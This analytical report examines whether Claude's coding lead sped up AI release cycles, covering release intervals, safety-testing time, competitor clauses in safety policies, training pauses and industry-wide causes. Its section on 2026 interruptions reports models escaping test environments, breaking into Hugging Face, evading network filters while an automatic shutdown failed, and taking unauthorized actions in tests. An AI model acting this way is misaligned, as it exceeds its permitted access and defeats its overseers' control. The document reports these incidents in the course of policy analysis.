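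Chinese models are also too far behind for most launches to be direct responses to American ones. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In a separate comparison, it put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a model four months behind matches a Claude model that Anthropic has since replaced two or three times.

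Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In their account, a leading company makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done and copy it, partly by distillation. Anthropic led the latest era, in which models work as agents, and may well have shown Chinese companies what to build and supplied some of the training material.

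How much Claude sped up the Chinese companies depends on what they would have copied without it. Their models' general ability would probably have improved almost as fast, since Moonshot named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Fable 5 as a model that K3 had yet to match. The effect on coding agents is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Google released their command-line agents only after Claude Code. If OpenAI and Google were following Anthropic too, the Chinese models of July 2025 might have arrived some months later without Claude.

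## Safety testing and forced delays

Shorter release intervals amount to racing only if companies took less care in order to shorten them. The clearest public evidence that this happened concerns OpenAI's safety tests, but it dates from April 2025, months before OpenAI began releasing flagship models faster.

### Testing time

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers got less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the eight people also described less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing the risks.

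OpenAI responded, in effect, that it had changed how it tests. Asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities OpenAI looks for and the safeguards they call for. Under the version published that month, OpenAI relies on automated tests and supplements them with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder. Automation is a legitimate way to save time, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI would put less effort into reducing risks.

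Testing shrank before launches became frequent, which suggests that frequent launches didn't cause the cut. OpenAI released o3 five days after the report, following a 132-day wait that was its longest between flagships since GPT-4o. The short gaps came the following winter. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, but not Anthropic, although Claude Code had already been out for six weeks.

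Several companies released models without timely safety reports in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its first coding-focused model of the period, without a system card, which describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after opening the model to users, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. A late or missing report doesn't prove that a company tested less, but three cases at different companies within about four months suggest that they were under a common pressure.

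Frequent releases don't actually force a company to test each model for less time, because it can test several at once:

models in testing = testing time / interval between releases

OpenAI has released a flagship model every 58 days on average since GPT-5. If it tested each one for six months, as it did GPT-4, about three would be in testing at any time. That would take more staff, but the bigger problem is that every model would be six months old at launch. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, so a six-month-old model is about 7 points behind a new one, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Each week of testing puts a model about a quarter of a point further behind. The temptation to cut tests therefore depends on how fast the frontier advances, and it would be just as strong if every company launched only once a year.

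Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model, so a year-by-year comparison has to use whatever dates are public.

| Model | Released | Known time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Safety work before release |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | – | Days, sometimes under a week | Time given to testers |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | About a month | End of initial development to release |
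| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days | Announcement of Mythos, the model behind it, to release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 27 days | First public warning about its hacking ability to release |

The 2026 figures are only rough limits on testing time. More training follows "initial development", so testers probably had the finished GPT-5.5 for less than a month. Mythos and Astra existed before their makers announced anything, so the companies had more than 63 days to test Mythos and more than 27 to test Astra. The table shows that GPT-4's six months of testing had become unusual, but it doesn't show that testing time kept shrinking after 2025.

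The number of days outside evaluators get to test a model may soon matter less at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work on the company's premises to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

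The clause names no company and applies only if a rival has released something dangerous without adequate protection, so OpenAI can't test less just because a rival launched first. OpenAI cites these conditions in defending the clause, but it also judges whether they are met. If every company adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the company it was responding to, and the least careful developer would determine the minimum for all of them.

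Anthropic cites a similar worry as its reason for a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which dates from September 2023, used to require Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, drops the commitment to pause and allows more flexible responses, Semafor reports. Anthropic (2026) presents the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest.

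Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of the strictest measures, such as strong security against theft, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a careful competitor can raise Anthropic's standards. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

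Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release models whenever its own arguments persuade it, though he appreciates its honesty about this. Other critics object that Anthropic never told them the original pledge depended on what other companies did.

Anthropic doesn't name the competitors it has in mind either. But it dropped the pledge the same winter many insiders thought it had taken the lead in coding, so its apparent lead did not make it feel able to promise a pause. This is evidence against the hope that a careful company can take the lead and then use it to slow down. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made other companies less careful, because OpenAI had adopted its clause ten months earlier.

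### The interruptions of 2026

Work at OpenAI or Anthropic was interrupted four times in or just before the second half of 2026. These interruptions are a partial test of how rivals respond when a leading company has to stop.

| Interruption | Dates | Main releases by US rivals meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 off the market | 12 June to 1 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview) |
| GPT-5.6 open only to a limited group | 26 June to 9 July | Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 |
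| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training | Disclosed on 18 August | Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, in the two weeks before the disclosure |
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation | 20 September to 1 October | Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon (limited) |

#### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos that refuses security work. Willison recounts that in April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release because it could find security flaws and work out how to exploit them. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, according to gonioai's *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (2026).

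Rivals kept to roughly their usual pace while Fable 5 was unavailable. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta made 19 main releases between 1 January and 17 November 2026, an average of 1.1 per 19 days. The 19 days without Fable 5 contained one, the preview of GPT-5.6. This is a very insensitive test, because even three releases in that time would not have been remarkable. At the average rate, chance would produce three or more about 10% of the time and four or more about 3% of the time.

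The delay of Google's flagship model is slightly more informative. Pichai had promised the model for June, but Google held it back even though Fable 5, a strong competitor, was unavailable for the second half of that month. However, Google could expect Fable 5 to return, and it also had to match OpenAI's models, which were still on sale.

This was the closest thing in 2026 to a test of what happens when Anthropic drops out. There is no sign that any rival relaxed, as Karnofsky would predict. But Anthropic hadn't really dropped out. The order covered only its two strongest models, so Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8, which scored within half a point of the standard GPT-5.5 on the ECI. Also, no company would change its plans for the next year over an absence that might end any day.

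OpenAI had to wait 13 days to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, at the government's request. xAI released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 at the end of that wait, on 8 and 9 July. They would have gained more from the delay by launching in its first week, so the timing doesn't suggest that they were hurrying to exploit it.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own development after an accident and a test result. In July 2026 it disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit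 them without a person guiding each step. The framework contains the clause about rivals, but it also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and reports that the company denied the pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The exact dates are unclear, because OpenAI also stopped some research runs immediately after the incident and let them resume one by one.

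According to OpenAI's post, its new systems for monitoring models during training and testing use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor, a rare figure for the overhead of safety measures. OpenAI also said that the move to more secure environments had delayed its research.

Those delays barely appear in the release record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause and initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, 2026). Astra came out 69 days after GPT-5.6, a gap only five days longer than the previous one. These dates fit two explanations. Astra may have been nearly finished when the pause began, or OpenAI might otherwise have released it in August, as the July report of an early GPT-6 suggests, in which case the pause hid a speed-up.

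The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot through it. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run first and decided later to pause the rest, according to its incident report, as cited in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced the wider pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards.

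Rivals probably didn't rush to take advantage of the pause, even though they released more models than usual. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta made three main releases in those 11 days, when their average rate for 2026 would give 0.7. Chance would produce three or more only about 4% of the time. But Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 came out on 21 and 22 September, before anybody outside OpenAI was likely to know about the pause. Only Gemini 4 Argon came after the announcement, and Google can't have built it in five days. Google also gave Argon to just a few cybersecurity partners at first, which makes it less likely that it was trying to exploit OpenAI's absence.

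OpenAI itself kept releasing models, because pausing the training of future models doesn't affect finished ones. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, four days after announcing the pause. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Even if the pause delayed it by the full 11 days, the gap without the pause would have been 64 days, the same as the gap before GPT-5.6.

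#### Anthropic's unannounced pause

In mid-August, just before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies and suggested their release schedules might now diverge.

The contrast was partly misleading, because Anthropic had been slowing some of its own work. On 1 September it disclosed that it had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in tests. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time of the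 disclosure. Anthropic still released models faster than before. Fable 5.1 came about 39 days after Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 followed about 21 days later.

The release dates alone suggest that Anthropic sped up that summer. They don't show that it had paused training. They also don't show a model that, according to the newsletter Pondero AI, Anthropic had built but had no plan to release, and that was stronger than Mythos 5 on a new benchmark. OpenAI couldn't see the pause either, so the pause couldn't have given it a reason to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this problem with secrecy.

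### What a short interruption can test

An interruption of two or three weeks, like a rival's launch, can only change the release dates of models that are nearly ready. A company that saw OpenAI pause in August and moved people and chips into a new training run would probably have nothing to release until 2027. The evidence so far is therefore limited to launch dates, and it can't show whether rivals started or cancelled larger projects because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused.

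A company can also make up for a pause by cutting other work. If a pause delays training by two weeks and the company then cuts testing by two weeks, it launches on time but with less care overall. A pause that doesn't delay the launch might have been harmless, because other work was the bottleneck, or it might have used up time meant for something else.

The companies' motives are also hard to determine. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists some cynical explanations for the slowdown, including that the companies wanted to spend less before selling shares to the public or had run out of computing power. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. He expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

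OpenAI says its later pause hurt it competitively, and it now wants common thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards work (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that company leaders increasingly say they can't safely slow the race alone. Anthropic changed its policy in February for this reason, but both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work alone that summer. They found that they could stop for a few weeks without an obvious loss of position. It is less clear that they could stop for six months, given the 7 ECI points at stake.

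#### Governments and release dates

From June 2026, a launch date is also weaker evidence of a company's own decision. The White House finished a private review process for new models by early August. SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that the process is voluntary and that some closed models may face a 30-day review with classified cybersecurity tests. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has said the United States won't be "putting on brakes", so the government is delaying particular models without trying to slow the industry.

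A fixed 30-day review would delay every launch equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Reviews of varying length will change those gaps, making it harder to tell whether one company is responding to another. The two release dates of GPT-5.6 already make this harder. If a review takes a month, a company can respond to a rival's launch within days only if its own model has already been reviewed.

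The review does not cover open-weight models, so a company that releases its weights can launch up to 30 days sooner than a closed competitor with an equally good model. At its usual rate of progress, the frontier gains about one ECI point in 30 days. A 30-day head start would close only a quarter of the four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

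## Causes shared by the whole industry

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading companies all gained a new way of training models, better programming tools, more chips and customers who could switch suppliers by changing a setting. Any of these could have shortened release intervals even if Claude had been mediocre at programming. Each can be tested in much the same way as Claude's lead, by checking whether it arrived before the intervals shortened and at the companies whose intervals shortened.

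### Improving a model without building a new one

Until 2024, building a much better model usually required a new pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Such a run needs long preparation, and the company has little to sell until it is nearly over. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from an existing model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug in a program, and a computer runs the program's tests on each. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. One common method then gives each passing attempt a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing attempt a weight of −0.25, and the training software uses these weights to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the company needs tasks that the model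 can solve only some of the time. The company can release the model after a few weeks of training and then continue training it.

Programming suits this method unusually well. Much software comes with tests, so a computer can mark an attempt quickly without a person, whereas there is no such test for a business plan. Public code also contains a huge number of bugs that somebody has already fixed. Coding agents work in much the same way when customers use them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-Codex runs code and tests to check its reviews, and that it worked alone for more than seven hours at a time on large tasks, fixing test failures along the way.

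If reinforcement learning made frequent releases possible, a company would release coding models faster than other models even without competition from Claude. That makes OpenAI's rapid release of coding models in 2025 weaker evidence of pressure from Claude, so it gives less support to one argument against Anthropic.

The extra training can take much less compute than the original training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train V3 and another 0.6 × 10²⁴, or 18% more, to turn it into R1. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1. DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3, although it may have begun the extra training before V3's release.

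Reinforcement learning doesn't always take this little computing power. Epoch AI assumes that xAI built Grok 4 on the same pretraining as Grok 3, and its estimate allows for reinforcement learning that used 10% to 100% as much computing power as the pretraining. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok 3.

The spread of reinforcement learning only loosely matches the timing of faster releases. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek gave other companies a working example to study in January 2025. If the method alone had set the pace, the gaps between flagship releases should have shrunk during 2025. OpenAI's gaps stayed at roughly 100 days until that November, Google's longest gap of the year was 238 days, and Meta went a year without a new flagship. The pooled gap had also begun to shrink in the first half of 2024, before any company had released a reasoning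 model. Reinforcement learning made small, frequent releases possible, but other factors determined when companies started making them.

### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether models had begun to improve faster, not whether companies were releasing them more often. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

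They fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time. A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. They then repeated this, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out.

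Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish the exact growth rate or whether the change was sudden.

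A single straight line, with no acceleration, best predicted scores on WeirdML. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. This supports the idea that the gains came from training on particular kinds of task. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

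More frequent releases could make progress look faster than it is, because each release adds a data point and busy periods then carry more weight. To avoid this, the researchers drew a straight line between successive record scores and read off a value for every day. If the record rises from 140 to 150 in 100 days, the daily values are the same whether one model made the whole gain or four evenly spaced models added 2.5 points each. The main result held with this method and with three other ways of preparing the data, so more launches alone don't explain the faster progress.

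#### How exact is April 2024?

Epoch AI separately estimates that the speed-up began on 8 April 2024, 73 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released. If that date is exact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have been the cause.

Epoch AI estimated the date of the speed-up by fitting two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI, and choosing the joint that gave the closest fit. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the joint and 15 after it. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on randomly resampled data, the 90% range for the date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released within that range, so the estimate can't establish whether the model or the speed-up came first. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with smooth exponential growth, in which progress would speed up gradually and not at an exact date.

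April is an odd date for reasoning models too, because o1-preview came out on 12 September. The method may explain this. The two lines have to meet, so a sudden jump in scores pushes the joint back to an earlier date, by roughly

shift = size of jump / (later slope − earlier slope)

o1-preview scored about five points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 84 days earlier, and the old trend accounts for only about two of those points. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, the remaining jump of three points moves the date where the two trend lines meet back by about five months, from September to April. An estimate of April 2024 is therefore compatible with a speed-up that began with reasoning models in September. METR's time horizon gives a later date, with progress 40% faster from October 2024.

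If the faster pace began in September or October, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have caused it, but OpenAI would have had only 84 days to develop a new kind of training, build a model with it and release it.

The estimate is more useful for ruling out later causes. Claude Code came out six months after the end of the estimated range, and Opus 4.5 came out fifteen months after it, so neither can have caused this speed-up. The best ECI score rose at a nearly constant rate from September 2024 to June 2026, so there is no clear sign of a second speed-up. Unless progress would otherwise have slowed, Claude's coding advances of 2025 didn't make the frontier move faster in that period. They could still have led companies to divide the same progress into more releases.

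### AI that helps to build AI

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that if AI can help to improve AI, even in a very limited way, companies that benefit should release models and products more and more often. Based on the release record, he thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under this argument, a coding model can speed up work on its successor without rewriting itself. A released model's parameters stay fixed, but Anthropic's engineers can use Claude Code to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's can do the same with Codex. SwiftAlerts, which made this version of the argument, concedes that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

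The pattern didn't last, either. Less than three weeks after Mollick's remark, xAI and Meta began releasing models every four to six weeks, while the gaps between OpenAI's flagships were growing. Perhaps the slower companies had obtained good coding agents by then, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell theirs. If so, the argument can no longer be used to predict which companies will be fast.

Altman said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, and an account from inside OpenAI makes this believable. Willison (2026) quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck, who spent $10,000 automating his research at OpenAI with Codex. D'Oosterlinck says Codex reads the relevant internal discussions, fetches colleagues' experimental code and sets up an experiment, including technical choices that would have taken him much more effort. Neither Altman nor D'Oosterlinck said how much sooner the models arrived.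 GPT-5.3-Codex came out 56 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, nearly twice as long as the gap between that flagship and the one before it.

Epoch AI tried to measure the effect by studying 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of working days contained an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more, compared with 2.0% a year earlier.

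That 2.0% is only two days out of 101, because the project opened in mid-April 2025. The next two quarters give a firmer baseline of about nine days in 1,000, or 0.9%. The rise from that baseline is larger but starts later, in the first quarter of 2026, when the share was 5.1%.

Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on time saved, since without AI the contributors would have built less or built something different. The three models' estimates also varied, with the highest for a typical change 2.5 times the lowest. Even so, the timing makes it very unlikely that AI-written code started OpenAI's winter rush, though it may have helped sustain it. OpenAI's first short gap ended with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, when only about 1% of days reached the 24-hour mark. By the time the share reached 8%, the gaps between flagships were lengthening.

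More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. METR (2026) estimated how much faster researchers at Anthropic were working from an eightfold rise in code output. One version of its calculation uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. With the same amount of other work, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^*a*, which is 1.7 if *a* is 0.25, for example, or 2.8 if it is 0.5. METR's conclusion barely changed when it assumed that code was easier or harder to substitute for other work.

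The Next Web relays a related objection from The Register, that checking, testing and deployment may expand to absorb the time that faster coding saves. Even if they don't, faster coding shortens only one part of the release cycle. If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day cycle, tripling its speed shortens the cycle only to 80 days.

### Money, computing power and close rivals

Computing power has grown too steadily to explain a sudden change in the release pace. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, with no reliable sign of acceleration through May.

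Companies may have begun to use their growing computing power differently. With four times the computing power, a company can train one model with four times as much computation, or four models with the same amount as before. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4's training computation at about 24 times GPT-4's, so training a model of that size would occupy the same data centre for about a month. If computing time were the only limit, the richest companies could have trained a new flagship model every month or two.

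The industry had plenty of money for frequent releases. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a newsletter from early 2026, reports that four cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. But a company's wealth did not reliably predict how often it released models. Meta had ample money in 2025 and still released no flagship for a year, while Alibaba, which had less access to advanced chips, released four general models in 92 days.

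Extra competitors automatically shorten the pooled gap between releases, but they shorten one company's own gaps only if that company reacts. It has more reason to react when rivals are close. A rival improving at the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year catches up with an unchanged model in 130 days if it starts five points behind, and in 26 days if it starts one point behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the performance gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost and reliability.

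Of the shared causes, close competition best fits the start of the record. GPT-4's year at the top ended in February 2024, and the pooled gap was already falling in the months around that date. But close competition doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't start releasing flagships more often until late 2025.

### Customers who switch

Vercel runs a service that passes developers' requests to whichever AI model they choose, so it can see how quickly they change models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most Sonnet traffic in its first full month. Opus 4.7 had nearly a quarter of Opus traffic for April 2026, although it only came out on the 16th. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that by November, AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and most traffic went to models less than two months old.

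Customers also move between companies. OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel's AI Gateway tripled between March and April 2026, after GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to the June edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Tunguz estimates that after five months a model keeps between a high single-digit percentage and 40% of its customers, while ordinary business software keeps roughly 90%. A company that expects to lose most of its customers within five months has a good reason to release a new model before then.

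The pressure is probably weaker than these figures suggest. Vercel's customers chose a service designed for switching between models, and Anthropic loses nothing when one of them moves from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K3 handled nearly two-thirds of all Kimi traffic within two weeks of its launch, but Vercel found that nearly all of this was new demand. Spending also shifted less than traffic. Anthropic received 61% of it in April and, according to Vercel's July index, 61% again in June. The data start in October 2025, so they can't show whether switching became easier before the gaps between releases began to shorten.

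The newest models seem to have become less attractive to developers since then. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported this in 2026, and Tunguz found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, another service that passes on requests. The share of traffic going to models within 10% of the best score fell from 17.5% in November 2025 to 14.6% in May 2026, counting only the popular models that OpenRouter lists by name. On Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* in mid-November 2026, slightly more teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model over a year old, than used Opus 5.5.

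If buyers mostly want a model that is cheap and good enough, a company gains less from releasing a new flagship and more from releasing a new small model. That would fit the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Google released several cheaper models between flagships.

### How the causes combine

These causes can reinforce each other, and a formula much like the one that shops use to decide how often to restock gives a rough idea of how. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by *r* points a year, and the company releases a model every *T* years. Just before each launch, its customers are *rT* points behind what the company could offer them. On average, they are *rT*/2 points behind. Let *k* be the revenue the company loses each year for every point of that shortfall, and *F* the cost of preparing one release. The total yearly cost is

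*F*/*T* + *krT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*F* / (*kr*))

Reinforcement learning lowers *F* because a release no longer needs its own pretraining run. Computing power and AI-written code raise *r* and may also lower *F*. Close rivals, customers who switch, and Claude's lead in coding all raise *k*.

Because of the square root, *F*/(*kr*) must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the interval. The average gap between OpenAI's flagship releases fell from 113 days to 58 after GPT-5, which requires a 3.8-fold fall in the ratio. OpenAI's rate of progress rose by only about a tenth, so by this formula nearly all of the change came from cheaper releases or greater losses from waiting. These numbers are rough, because the formula assumes steady progress and ignores rivals' launch dates. But they make it unlikely that OpenAI released models faster mainly because it had learned to improve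 them faster.

### How Anthropic may have fed these causes

Anthropic can be partly responsible for a cause that affects the whole industry. Of these causes, it contributed least to reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI previewed o1 five months before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek released R1 a month before Anthropic's release.

Anthropic had more influence by proving that coding pays. In April 2026, it received 55% of the money that Vercel's customers spent on models for building software. Rivals could see how much Claude Code was earning, and OpenAI's managers cited Anthropic when they moved people and computing power to Codex. In the formula's terms, Anthropic's success raised their estimate of *k*. Somebody else might have proved the same thing a little later, though. Programmers had been paying for GitHub Copilot since 2022, and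 Cursor had built a business that SpaceX valued at $60 billion.

Anthropic also sold its coding tools to rivals. Some xAI employees were writing code with Claude, and The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Meta introduced an internal leaderboard of token use called "Claudeonomics". Three months later, Meta began releasing models every few weeks. The timing suggests that Claude may have helped Meta release models faster, but Meta also had new leaders and a new model family by then. Token counts also measure how much people use AI, which may have little to do with how much useful work they finish.

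Anthropic was one of the new close rivals. Its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year as the leading model. This was ordinary competition in general ability, and it came before programmers had much reason to prefer Claude.

Anthropic's contribution to the later pace depends partly on how soon coding agents would have spread without it. Google was testing Jules two months before Claude Code came out, and OpenAI released its command-line agent 51 days after, so the head start may have been short. Even if Claude Code brought useful agents to the industry six months sooner, that would hardly matter if agents save only a few days on each release, but the effect could keep growing long after rivals caught up if each generation of agents makes the next one arrive sooner.

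### Telling the explanations apart

Causes shared by the whole industry would explain some of the evidence against Anthropic equally well. Reinforcement learning would speed up coding releases with or without Claude, and any close competition would make companies launch soon after their rivals.

OpenAI's image and voice releases also sped up in 2026, which suggests a shared cause. More computing power and better development tools would speed up models of every kind, while pressure from Claude would not. The amount of progress per year also helps distinguish the causes. If a company had become better at building models, its scores should have climbed faster, whereas pressure from rivals or customers could produce more launches with smaller gains. The clearest test will be whether Anthropic's rivals release models less often when Claude loses its lead in coding, because only the argument that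 Anthropic sped up the race predicts this.

| Explanation | When gaps should shorten | Releases that should speed up most | Progress per year | Prediction that sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | From late 2024 | Coding and mathematics | Faster on checkable tasks | Little speed-up on work that is hard to check |
| AI-assisted development | From early 2026 | All kinds | Faster | Companies with the best coding agents speed up first |
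| More money and computing power | Gradually, with no sudden break | All kinds | Faster if growth in computing power accelerates | Companies with the most chips speed up first |
| Closer rivals | From early 2024, as models draw level | Flagships | About the same, in smaller steps | Launches follow any close rival's, whatever it is good at |
| Customers who switch | As switching becomes easier | Models that developers buy through an API | About the same, in smaller steps | Little speed-up where customers are loyal |
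| Claude's lead in coding | After February 2025, November 2025 or June 2026 | Coding | About the same, with more effort on coding | Gaps lengthen when Claude loses its lead |
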